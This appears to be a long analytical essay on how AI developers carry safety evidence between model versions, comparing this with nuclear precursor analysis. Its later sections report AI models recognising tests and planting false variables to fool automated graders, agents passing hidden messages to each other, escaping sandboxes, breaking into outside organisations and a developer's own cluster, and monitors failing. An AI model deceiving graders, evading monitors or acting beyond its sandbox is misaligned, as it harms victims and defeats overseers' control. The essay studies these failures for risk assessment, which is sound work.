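A model that passes is exempt from evaluation by independent outsiders. The developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including access to its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so the exemption could save about a month. This seems sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already had a full assessment.

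The test is weakest on propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, because the benchmarks measure only what it can do. The developer just has to know of no important difference in propensities between the two models, and a developer that looks less carefully will find fewer differences. A new model with the same skills as the old one but a greater tendency to deceive could pass, and it would then be exempt from review by the outside evaluators who might have noticed.

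A benchmark that both models complete perfectly would also satisfy the second condition, even if the new model is much more capable. The Commission asks for state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin, which should rule this out, but it doesn't say how much room for improvement a benchmark must leave. Appendix 2 also doesn't specify whether a model that passed the test can become the reference for the next one. If it can, minor increases could add up over several releases.

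If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. A company that replaces its models every three months could have withdrawn the new model by then.

### Anthropic's argument from experience

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used evidence up to 20 August 2025 to assess Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Setting the scope in advance is good practice, since a company that has already built its next model may be tempted to define the scope to include it.

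In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed experience with earlier models first among its reasons to expect little risk of sabotage. In the April *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic calls this the "continuity argument" and says it deserves less weight now, because the jump in capabilities from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between previous releases.

Anthropic also discounted some older experiments in which its researchers had deliberately tried to train misaligned models. The researchers found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. But they had used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview's much greater ability "significantly limits" its confidence that the finding still held.

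To make up for this, Anthropic gathered new evidence by testing Mythos Preview's alignment, monitoring its training and observing its behaviour in an internal trial. It also searched for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and found none that scored highly. Because only a small group of customers had access, Anthropic left out the ways outside use could lead to harm. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

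This is a good example of how to rewrite an analysis, because Anthropic explains why it trusts some of the old evidence less. But "less weight" is vague, so a reader can't tell whether the rating would have stayed at "very low" if Anthropic had given the continuity argument no weight.

The argument appeared again in August as Claim 3.1 of the risk report. The claim is that Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 are unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic reasons that it trained both models in much the same way as their predecessors, that severe, widespread misalignment in those predecessors would have come to light, and that none did.

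thezvi accepts two parts of this claim but thinks Anthropic puts too much weight on another. He also doubts that the company would notice the warning signs, since it found the first three break-ins only through a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI.

Claim 3.1 is one of four arguments behind Anthropic's rating of "very unlikely" for this kind of misalignment. According to their headings, two of the arguments conclude that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Two of Anthropic's arguments, from experience with earlier models and from the alignment tests, depend heavily on the assumption that models can't hide what they are doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such misalignment is 10% before any evidence, and that each of these two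 arguments cuts the odds by a factor of five. If the two are independent, the chance falls to about 0.4%. If both depend entirely on that assumption, the second adds nothing to the first, and the chance is about 2%.

### Pooling, discarding and discounting

Statisticians can use a number to set how much less weight evidence from an earlier model gets. Suppose an old version of an agent attempted a forbidden action once in 1,000 tests, and the new version has not attempted it in 200 tests. An analyst could pool the two records, discard the old one, or include the old one with less weight.

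The calculation needs a starting assumption about the failure rate. A common choice is a distribution called Beta(0.5, 0.5), which has about as much influence as one earlier test that counted as half a failure and half a success. The analyst then adds the real results. The old ones are multiplied by a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

mean failure rate = (0.5 + w × old failures + new failures) / (1 + w × old tests + new tests)

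This is a simple case of a power prior, in which the analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to the power of a weight, w. If w is 0.2, the 1,000 old tests, with their one failure, count as 200 tests with 0.2 failures.

| Treatment of the old tests | Weight | Calculation | Mean failure rate | 95% chance that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 1 | 1.5 / 1,201 | 0.00125 | 0.0033 |
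| Discount | 0.2 | 0.7 / 401 | 0.00175 | 0.0059 |
| Discard | 0 | 0.5 / 201 | 0.0025 | 0.0095 |

The estimate doubles when the analyst throws out the only failure because 200 clean tests are weak evidence, so the starting assumption has more influence. A new version with a true failure rate of 1%, ten times the rate in the old tests, would still have a 13% chance of passing all 200.

Pooling is more dangerous when the new version is worse. If it had failed three of the 200 tests, pooling would give a failure rate of about 0.4%, while the new tests alone would give 1.7%. If the rate were still 0.1%, three or more failures would occur in only about one in 900 sets of 200 tests, so the analyst should conclude that the versions differ and drop the old record.

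The weight given to an earlier version's results is a judgement, and no formula can calculate it from the test results of two versions alone. To help choose it, an analyst could look at the developer's earlier pairs of versions and see which weight would have best predicted the newer version's results from the older one's. The weight should also depend on the type of change. It should be near 1 if engineers only moved the model to new servers, and much lower if they retrained it from scratch.

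It makes sense to weight the earlier model's evidence separately for each input to the risk model, because a new version may keep its predecessor's filters while gaining new skills. The developer should choose the weights before it sees the new results, since afterwards it could pick the ones that give the most favorable estimate. It could also publish the estimate at several weights. The choice of weights hardly matters if the risk is acceptable even when the old data are given zero weight.

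### Generic and plant-specific data

Nuclear analysts face the same choice when they estimate how often a component fails. They usually start with generic industry data and update it with the plant's own record. In the earlier valve example, pooling the two records gave a failure rate of about 0.13%, and the plant's record alone gave 0.4%. With a weight of 0.1, the industry's 5 failures in 5,000 attempts count as 0.5 failures in 500. Adding the plant's 2 failures in 500 attempts gives 2.5 in 1,000, or 0.25%.

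The nuclear analyst has a better basis for choosing the weight. With records from dozens of plants, the analyst can measure how much failure rates vary between plants. If they vary little, the generic data should get a high weight. An AI developer may have records of ten million sessions, but if they come from five models, it has only five models from which to estimate how much models differ. More sessions with those models would make the estimate for each more precise but wouldn't show how much a sixth might differ.

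Generic data also come from components that are mostly still in use elsewhere, so operators of a plant with a new valve can keep learning from similar valves. An AI developer's older models are usually weaker than its new one, and customers may give the older models easier work.

### Sudden changes between versions

Two models can be close on one measure and far apart on another. thezvi notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index of general capabilities, which he equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, however, the difference was much larger:

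| Model | Score on the research-substitution test |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

An analyst who looked only at the general index would probably have carried over most of the evidence about Mythos 5 to Model 2. That would have been a mistake when assessing the risk that AI takes over AI research. Mythos 5 also scored lower than Mythos Preview, so nobody could have predicted Model 2's result by extending a line through the other two scores. thezvi suspects that Anthropic specialised Model 2 for internal work, which would explain why the improvement did not show up in the general index.

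Gradual progress on individual steps can also produce a sudden change on a whole task. If a task has ten independent steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it finishes the task in about 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it finishes in about 35% of attempts, and at 95% in about 60%. Dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks have many steps, so a modest improvement in basic skills could mean that an earlier model's failure is no longer evidence that a newer model would fail.

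In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". This weakens Claim 3.1 in particular, because experience with smaller models would not predict a sudden change.

### Tests that no longer separate models

A test is saturated when the best models do so well on it that it can no longer measure their improvement. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR described even its newly expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

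According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on a set that had 19 software tasks that would take a human more than eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few difficult tasks left, the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is so wide that a successor could have double the time horizon and still get a similar result.

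When tests stop working, developers turn to evidence that is harder to compare across models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A survey can catch what a benchmark misses, but its results are a poor baseline for the next model because different people may answer next time, and employees used to a capable model may expect more of its successor.

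By August the problem was worse. In *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Axios quoted Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in those in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

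The obvious remedy is to write harder tests and run both versions on them. That requires the old version to be available and to work with the new test software. When METR moved to its expanded task set, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer public, some needed major changes to their scaffolds, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). A developer can keep its old models, along with the scaffolds it tested them in, so that they are still available for retesting.

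### Models that suspect a test

Comparing two versions also becomes unreliable if one is better at recognising tests. The old version's good results might reflect how it behaves in general, while the new version's equally good results might reflect only how it behaves when it detects a test.

*Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity also found awareness of being tested that it had not put into words. In some cases it reasoned about how a grader would see its work and planted false variables to fool automated checks, without any trace in its written reasoning. The 29% is therefore probably an underestimate, and an analyst can't fix the comparison just by removing the transcripts in which the model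 mentions a test.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that retraining has given a new version a harmful habit that shows up in 2% of its tasks, and that without the habit it would fail in 0.1% of tasks. If the habit appears equally often in tests, 200 clean tests reduce that 5% chance to about 0.1%. If the model recognises every test and behaves well, the same 200 clean tests leave the chance at 5%. thezvi thinks that test awareness undermines Anthropic's alignment tests quite a bit in general, and much more if the model is dangerous, which is the case the tests most need to detect.

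What a model writes about its situation is not a reliable guide either. In one of the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation while it attacked a real system. Anthropic found that the model had clear evidence it was on the real internet and that its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the target was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

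Researchers can help decide whether old evidence still counts by making the same scenario look more or less like a test. If a model's behaviour barely changes, its test results are more likely to apply to real use. Running the experiment on both the earlier model and the new one would show whether the new one is more sensitive to the difference. The experiment doesn't work, though, if the model recognises the edits.

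Developers can also compare how often two versions attempt forbidden actions per million agent-hours of real work. thezvi considers trial use inside a company valuable if the company monitors it properly. The comparison requires equally thorough monitoring of both versions, because a monitor that catches twice as many attempts would make an unchanged model look twice as bad. The new version has no agent-hours until it is used, so this evidence arrives only after the decision to start using it.

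## How nuclear precursor analysis turns near misses into probabilities

Operating experience is weak evidence about the worst accidents because they are so rare. From 1969 to 1979, US commercial reactors ran for 432 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) and had one accident that severely damaged the fuel. If such accidents occur independently, this record fits any frequency from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 80 per reactor-year.

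Near misses are much more common than core damage accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which places serious near misses, called precursors, on paths to core damage and estimates how likely each was to end in core damage.

### The first report

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of commercial nuclear power. The NRC then had an independent group, the Lewis Committee, review it. In 1978 the committee recommended using more operating data and applying the study's methods to precursors as they occurred. In March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators, a relief valve stuck open, and the core was badly damaged. Oak Ridge National Laboratory began work on the precursor programme that June.

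Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls the timing unfortunate. People wanted to know quickly whether other plants had come close to the same accident, so the analysts focused more on how near each event had come to core damage than on how often each kind of event happened.

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, of which 52 had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in severe core damage. From these events they estimated a severe core damage rate of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years for US reactors. In a fleet of 70 reactors, that would mean an accident every three to eight years. Some probabilistic risk assessments had given frequencies 10 to 100 times lower.

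Three events supplied most of the estimate. Three Mile Island itself counted as a probability of 1. The other two were a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, started by an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks, and a 1978 power failure at Rancho Seco in California that gave operators false instrument readings while a steam generator ran dry. The three probabilities add up to 1.64. Dividing that by 432 reactor-years gives about 0.0038 per reactor-year, roughly five-sixths of the upper estimate.

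### The industry's "factor of thirty"

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reanalysed the most important events and concluded in September 1982 that the estimate was 30 times too high. The NRC replied in *Interim Research Information Letter 136 Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Minogue, 1983), which compared the two analyses.

| | Oak Ridge | INPO |
|---|---|---|
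| Three Mile Island | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Severe core damage per reactor-year | 0.0045 | 0.00076 |

INPO gave operators more credit for improvising, and it counted safety improvements that plants made after the events. It also spread the Three Mile Island accident over about 1,500 reactor-years worldwide without looking for other precursors in the additional years. That is a clear mistake, because it increases the exposure but not the count of events.

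Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, thought INPO had reached its factor of 30 by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the sums of the remaining probabilities. When he compared the frequencies like for like, they differed by a factor of four to seven.

INPO was right to raise the later improvements if the aim was to predict future accidents, but Minarick and Kukielka were estimating the risk in a past period. Dropping each bad event from the record once plants have fixed its cause would also make plants look safer than they are, because the next serious event will probably start some other way.

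Other critics found plain errors. The owner of the La Crosse plant in Wisconsin complained that the analysts had misunderstood the plant's cooling systems. Oak Ridge agreed, and said correcting the mistake would cut one event's probability from 0.018 to about 0.00012, a factor of 150. The NRC's current list of significant precursors still gives a 1971 loss of power at La Crosse a probability of 0.02, which looks like the uncorrected figure.

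After the reviews, Oak Ridge lowered its overall estimate slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety expected large disagreements to persist even if both sides used the same detailed event trees, because the estimates depended so much on judgement.

### From an event report to a probability

The programme depends on a supply of reports that most industries don't have. The law requires US plants to report failures of safety functions and departures from the conditions of their licences. The NRC also stations inspectors permanently at each plant, so Sattison considers compliance almost complete.

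According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), staff at Idaho National Laboratory then compare each report with a list of criteria, such as an emergency shutdown with complications, a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. They can also select an event if they judge from experience that it could have led to core damage. An NRC analyst reviews the selected events. A quick calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to rule one out.

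For the remaining events, the analyst maps what happened onto the NRC's own risk model of the plant by finding the accident sequences the event belongs to, marking the failed components as failed and adding anything important the model lacks. The analyst first calculates the risk assuming no help from the operators, then considers whether they could have repaired the equipment or used something else in its place. A second analyst checks the work. If the event turns out to be a precursor, the plant has 30 days to comment.

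The calculation depends on whether an initiating event, such as a loss of power, actually occurred. If it did, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability:

conditional core damage probability = P(core damage, given the initiating event and the failures that occurred)

Components that failed count as certain failures. Components that worked keep their usual probability of failure, because they might not have worked.

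If equipment was broken but no initiating event occurred, the analyst calculates how much this raised the probability of core damage over the time it was broken. Risk monitors use the same formula, but the precursor analyst applies it afterwards, when the duration is known.

In an example with invented numbers, a plant has two backup diesel generators, each with a 4% chance of not working. If neither works when outside power fails, there is a 10% chance that staff will restore power too late to save the core. One day the outside power fails, generator A doesn't start and generator B does. The conditional core damage probability is 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004. If both generators had started, it would have been 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.00016.

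Now suppose the outside power never failed, but a test shows that generator A had been broken for 60 days. If the plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year on average, the increase in core damage probability is:

0.03 × 60/365 × (0.004 − 0.00016) ≈ 0.000019

The broken generator is the same in both cases, but the first result is about 200 times higher because the plant needed it in that case. Both calculations assume that the fault in A could not also have affected B.

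The Browns Ferry fire shows why a near miss can have a high probability of meltdown even though nothing melted. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes how workers fetched cable from a warehouse and rigged temporary power connections to pumps that were not part of the emergency system. Nobody had required the warehouse to stock that cable, plants tested those pumps less thoroughly than safety equipment, and one mistake could have used up the little time available. The 39% is an estimate of how often such a rescue would fail.

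### Davis-Besse and overlapping failures

As of July 2024, the most recent event on the NRC's list of significant precursors was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 the plant was found to have cracked nozzles and a badly degraded reactor vessel head, the lid of the vessel that holds the fuel. Debris could also have clogged the sump from which emergency pumps would draw water after a leak, and the high-pressure pumps had a design weakness. The vessel never burst, so this was a degraded condition. The NRC estimated that the combined problems increased the probability of core damage by 0.006, or about 1 in 170.

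That number took a long time to produce because NRC researchers had to study the damaged metal in a laboratory and model how likely it was to give way. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2004) reported in November 2004 that the preliminary analysis had gone out for peer review only that September.

One of the programme's main strengths is that its analysts look for problems that overlap and assess them together. The NRC's inspectors usually rate each failure of a plant's performance separately, even if other equipment was out of service at the same time. A leaking vessel and a clogged sump are much more dangerous together than separately, because the sump matters most when the vessel leaks.

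Analysts also have to avoid counting ordinary maintenance twice. In an NRC example, one of two diesel generators was broken for three months, and the other was under maintenance for 15 hours of that time. The risk model already includes a generator being out for maintenance 1.48% of the time, or about 32 hours in three months, so the analyst adds nothing for the 15 hours. If the second generator had been out for a week, the analyst would calculate the risk for that week separately.

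### Thresholds and recent results

The programme sorts events by either of the two probabilities. When it reuses an inspection result, it relies on the finding's colour instead of an exact number.

| Probability or increase | Class of event | Inspection colour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Not a precursor | Green |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Precursor | White |
| 10 to 100 in a million | Precursor | Yellow |
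| 100 in a million or more | Important precursor | Red |
| 1,000 in a million (1 in 1,000) or more | Significant precursor | Red |

The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. The threshold for counting an initiating event as a precursor can be higher than 1 in a million, because at some plants a fairly routine loss of normal cooling would push the probability of core damage above that figure. In March 2024, for example, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut outside power to one set of safety equipment. The estimated probability of core damage was 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the event did not count as a precursor.

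*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024. Plants submitted 165 event reports, and the initial screening removed 141 of them (85%). Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. The tenth came from an inspection finding about a problem that the plant had not reported separately. Six of the ten involved diesel generators that were broken or unreliable for about three months or more, and none was close to being significant. The 2024 edition was still the newest annual report on the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page when the agency updated that page in July 2025.

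From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period in the programme's history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the combined risk. As in the 1970s, a few events accounted for most of the risk, so the combined figure depends heavily on how accurately analysts estimate those few.

### Why the sum counts some risk twice

The simplest way to turn precursors into an accident frequency is to add up their probabilities. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, write this estimator as a sum over the observed events, divided by the operating time:

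estimated core damage frequency = (sum of the precursors' conditional probabilities) / reactor-years

If 100 events each had a 1% chance of causing core damage, we would expect them to cause about one accident in total. But adding up the programme's conditional probabilities in this way can mislead, because each depends on what the analyst takes as given, and that differs between events.

Suppose an initiating event happens 0.1 times per reactor-year and leads to core damage only if two independent barriers both fail. The first fails 5% of the time and the second 1% of the time. The true frequency of core damage is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005 per reactor-year, or 0.5 accidents in 10,000 reactor-years.

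Over those 10,000 reactor-years, the initiating event happens about 1,000 times. In 950 cases the first barrier holds, and the analyst gives both barriers their usual chance of failing. In the other 50, the first barrier fails, leaving only the second.

| What happened | Events | Probability given to each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First barrier held | 950 | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 | 0.475 |
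| First barrier failed | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 0.975 |

Dividing 0.975 by 10,000 gives 0.0000975, almost twice the true frequency. The 50 failures already account for all the risk, because only in those cases did the first barrier fail. The analyst adds nearly the same risk again by giving the 950 successes another chance to fail.

The error grows if actual accidents are assigned a probability of 1. In the example, the 50 failures would be expected to produce an average of 0.5 core damage accidents. Raising the probability assigned to those accidents from 0.01 to 1 brings the total to about 1.47, nearly three times the correct figure. Wheatley and colleagues object to assigning Three Mile Island a probability of 1 on similar grounds, because the relief valve could have closed.

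Minarick and Kukielka acknowledged that the frequency they reported might be up to three times too high because of overcounting. According to Minogue, the NRC office that regulates reactors thought the overcounting might be considerably worse.

Degraded conditions are another source of double counting. When a pump is broken for a month, the analyst multiplies the probability of core damage given an initiating event by the number of initiating events expected in that month. But the sum already includes the initiating events that actually occurred. Minogue therefore argued that a frequency estimate should include only precursors in which an initiating event took place.

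### Correcting the sum

The analyst can correct the example by choosing one point in the accident sequence before looking at the data. They then count how often events reached that point and use the model for everything after it.

| Where counting stops | Calculation | Expected accidents in 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Failure of the first barrier | 50 × 0.01 | 0.5 |
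| Core damage | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |

All three methods are right on average. Counting accidents needs no model, but there is a 61% chance of seeing none in 10,000 reactor-years and so estimating a frequency of zero. Counting initiating events gives a much steadier estimate, but it will be wrong if the model has the wrong failure rate for either barrier. Counting failures of the first barrier is a compromise between the two. The overcounting comes from waiting until after each event to choose the counting point, based on how far that event went.

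The NRC's regulatory office proposed a correction of this kind in the early 1980s. It would have split every precursor into an observed part and a hypothetical part. Minogue noted that analysts would have to decide on the split in advance to avoid bias, which is hard to do for thousands of varied events.

Another option is to use the record only to estimate how often initiating events happen and how often each safety system fails, and then multiply these estimates in an ordinary event tree. Minogue reports that this gave 0.00067 per reactor-year for pressurised water reactors, the more common US type. This method avoids the double counting but loses the information that certain failures happened together. If the same maintenance error tends to disable two pumps, the sum of precursors will reflect that, but multiplying two separate failure rates won't.

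Statisticians later studied in more depth how to estimate the frequency of rare events from precursors. Bier (1993) did so in *Statistical Methods for the Use of Accident Precursor Data*, and Cooke and Goossens, as well as Abramson, proposed their own estimators. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares all three approaches with the simple sum, using precursors from 1990 to 1993, to see how much the sum's upward bias matters in practice.

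The programme's screening rules probably remove some of the bias too. Since 1988 they have excluded shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked. In the example, leaving out the 950 events in which the first barrier held would give exactly the right answer. Real plants have more barriers, so some double counting would remain.

### What the results are good for

Minogue considered ranking events the most reliable use of the method and estimating the frequency of core damage the least reliable. The further an analyst follows an accident sequence, the less of the result comes from observation. For example, Minarick and Kukielka had to estimate how often the backup water supply to the steam generators failed from only eight events. A ranking can still be correct despite errors in such estimates if the errors affect most events in a similar way. Ranking also doesn't require adding up the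 probabilities.

Trends are harder to interpret. According to Sattison, the frequency estimated from precursors fell from about 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1969–1979 to 0.16 in 1980–1981. Wheatley and colleagues estimate about 0.06 for US reactors from 1980 onwards. Plants made many safety improvements after Three Mile Island, so a large fall is believable. But the programme also changed its models and selection rules several times, and Sattison advises against drawing overall risk trends from its reports.

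The changes pushed the results in different directions. The NRC believes it undercounted precursors in the 1970s and 1980s because analysts usually ignored the failure of a single piece of safety equipment if a backup remained, but the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have exaggerated some events. Plants also file far fewer event reports now. Lochbaum found 3,861 for 1981 and 370 for the 2013 fiscal year, and attributes most of the fall to changes in the reporting rules.

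Recent data are more consistent but sparse. Hunter tested nine groups of precursors for trends over 2015–2024 and found only one, a decrease at boiling-water reactors that just reached statistical significance. With nine tests, one such result could easily be chance. With about seven precursors a year, even a gradual rise of a third over the decade would probably have gone undetected, so Hunter is too confident in taking the lack of increasing trends as a sign that plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working.

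Analysts can also use precursors to check a plant's PRA. One reviewer of the first report noticed that more than half of the failures in the backup water supply had occurred at Westinghouse plants whose systems an earlier reliability study had ranked as rather reliable. That is a good reason to look at the earlier study again, though it doesn't prove the study wrong. The NRC uses what it learns to update its own plant models, for instance by adding ways for equipment to fail together or for operators to recover. It also sends each analysis to the plant, which can use it to keep its living PRA up to date.

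Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, thought the programme had little practical value. By the time an analysis was finished, plants had usually fixed the problem or planned a fix, and he knew of no case in which the result had sped up or delayed a remedy. The long wait over Davis-Besse supports his view, but the NRC has sometimes been faster. Reyes reports that analysts finished preliminary work on a loss of power at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in less than two months, in time for the inspection team's report. They also analysed eight losses of power from the August 2003 blackout within four months of receiving the reports, and the NRC used the results in its plan to make the electricity grid more reliable.

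Faster analysis can also cause the NRC to miss overlapping failures, because it now completes some analyses before it has received every report about the same period. The agency doesn't redo the first analysis when this happens. It considers the overlap only if the later report leads to a separate analysis.

### Accidents that the model leaves out

An analyst can calculate a probability only for sequences that are in the risk model. In September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, a relief valve at Davis-Besse opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC now lists this as a significant precursor with a probability of 1 in 1,000. An analyst in 1977 might well have given it a much lower figure. *Understanding Accident Precursors* points out that few reactor engineers at the time would have believed operators could fail to recognise the symptoms of a stuck-open valve.

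This problem continued after the early years. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its models missed 30% of the US precursors between 2000 and 2010. In 2024 most of the models still didn't include fires or floods inside the plant, even though the Browns Ferry fire has the highest probability on the NRC's list of near misses. Analysts have to judge those hazards separately, often without a precise number.

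In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors, but it assigned no probability to another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or too poorly documented. A sum of precursor probabilities treats those 53 events as if they carried no risk. Sattison more usefully takes noteworthy events that don't fit the model as a sign that the model may be inadequate.

Analysts can then add the missing sequence, as they did in the first report by building special event trees for unusual events. But each addition makes new results harder to compare with old ones. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models in 2017 and had added high winds by 2020. A broken generator may therefore get a higher probability of core damage today than the same fault would have in 2015, even if the plant is no more dangerous.

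## What AI incidents have done to published risk ratings

Nuclear regulators can learn from near misses because plants must report them and regulators can fit them into an existing risk model. AI developers had a series of comparable events in 2026, when agents under test broke into other organisations' computers. Anthropic then raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low".

### Incidents, near misses, hazards and demonstrations

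An incident is an event that caused real harm. A near miss caused little or none, but could have caused serious harm had more gone wrong. A hazard found in testing is a dangerous condition, such as a sandbox with an open internet connection, that is noticed before it leads to an incident or near miss. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will misbehave in it.

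The same event can be an incident in one risk model and a near miss in another. A break-in that exposes a company's passwords is an incident for that company, but it is at most a near miss in a risk model whose end state is a catastrophe.

Incidents and near misses are direct evidence about the configuration in which they happened, while a demonstration is evidence about one branch of the event tree. After its own incidents, for example, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that was impossible to solve without attacking something out of bounds. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These figures estimate how often a model takes such an action in that situation, but not how often customers put a model in that situation.

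Break-ins during tests are harder to classify, because the victims were real but the models had been told to hack something and ran without the usual filters. These incidents count fully as evidence about how safely a developer runs its tests, which belongs in any risk model of internal use, but they are much weaker evidence about customers' agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during one hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. Applying the raw test rate to ChatGPT could therefore overstate the rate by a factor of 100, even for the same tasks.

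### The main events of 2026

| When | Model | Harm outside the developer | Time until the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Break-ins at outside organisations | About seven months |
| Between April and July | Claude Opus 4.7 | Bulk download of a company's user data, and deleted records | Up to three months |
| Between April and July | Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious software ran on 15 outside systems; break-in at a security company | Up to three months |
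| Between April and July | Anthropic's internal research model | Break-in at one company | Up to three months |
| From 11 July | OpenAI's Internal Model 1, with some actions by GPT-5.6 Sol | Theft of credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face | Eight days |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 | A false tip to police about a murder | Under 12 weeks |

The same barriers failed in all four of Anthropic's break-ins. The tests had the open internet connection described earlier, nobody was monitoring them live, and Anthropic had switched off the filters used in its released models, as it normally does when measuring hacking ability. The barriers that worked were mostly run by other organisations or depended on luck. The public software registry that hosted Mythos 5's malicious package removed it after about an hour. The internal research model stopped by itself after identifying its target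 as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, and found three incidents within a day. It notified the victims it could reach on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, six days after the discovery. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. The incidents had gone undetected for up to three months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

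Anthropic tested the missing safeguards on the three incidents it had studied closely and found that Claude Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked all three. The new live monitors also caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But an offline monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated. A risk model that treated the model's judgement and this monitor as independent barriers would have underestimated the risk, since the same false belief made both fail.

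The Hugging Face case involved more agents and gave more warning. OpenAI traces it to training runs in May, when agents that were supposed to work alone started leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service. One had reached the internet by 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what it meant. They repaired the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the hacking tests. The agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July.

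Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert went off. By then the agents had gone on to attack OpenAI itself and had gained full control of a research cluster there. The sandbox and network restrictions had failed, and although OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in much of its other work, it didn't do so in these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part, but so many were running that a few refusals couldn't stop the attack.

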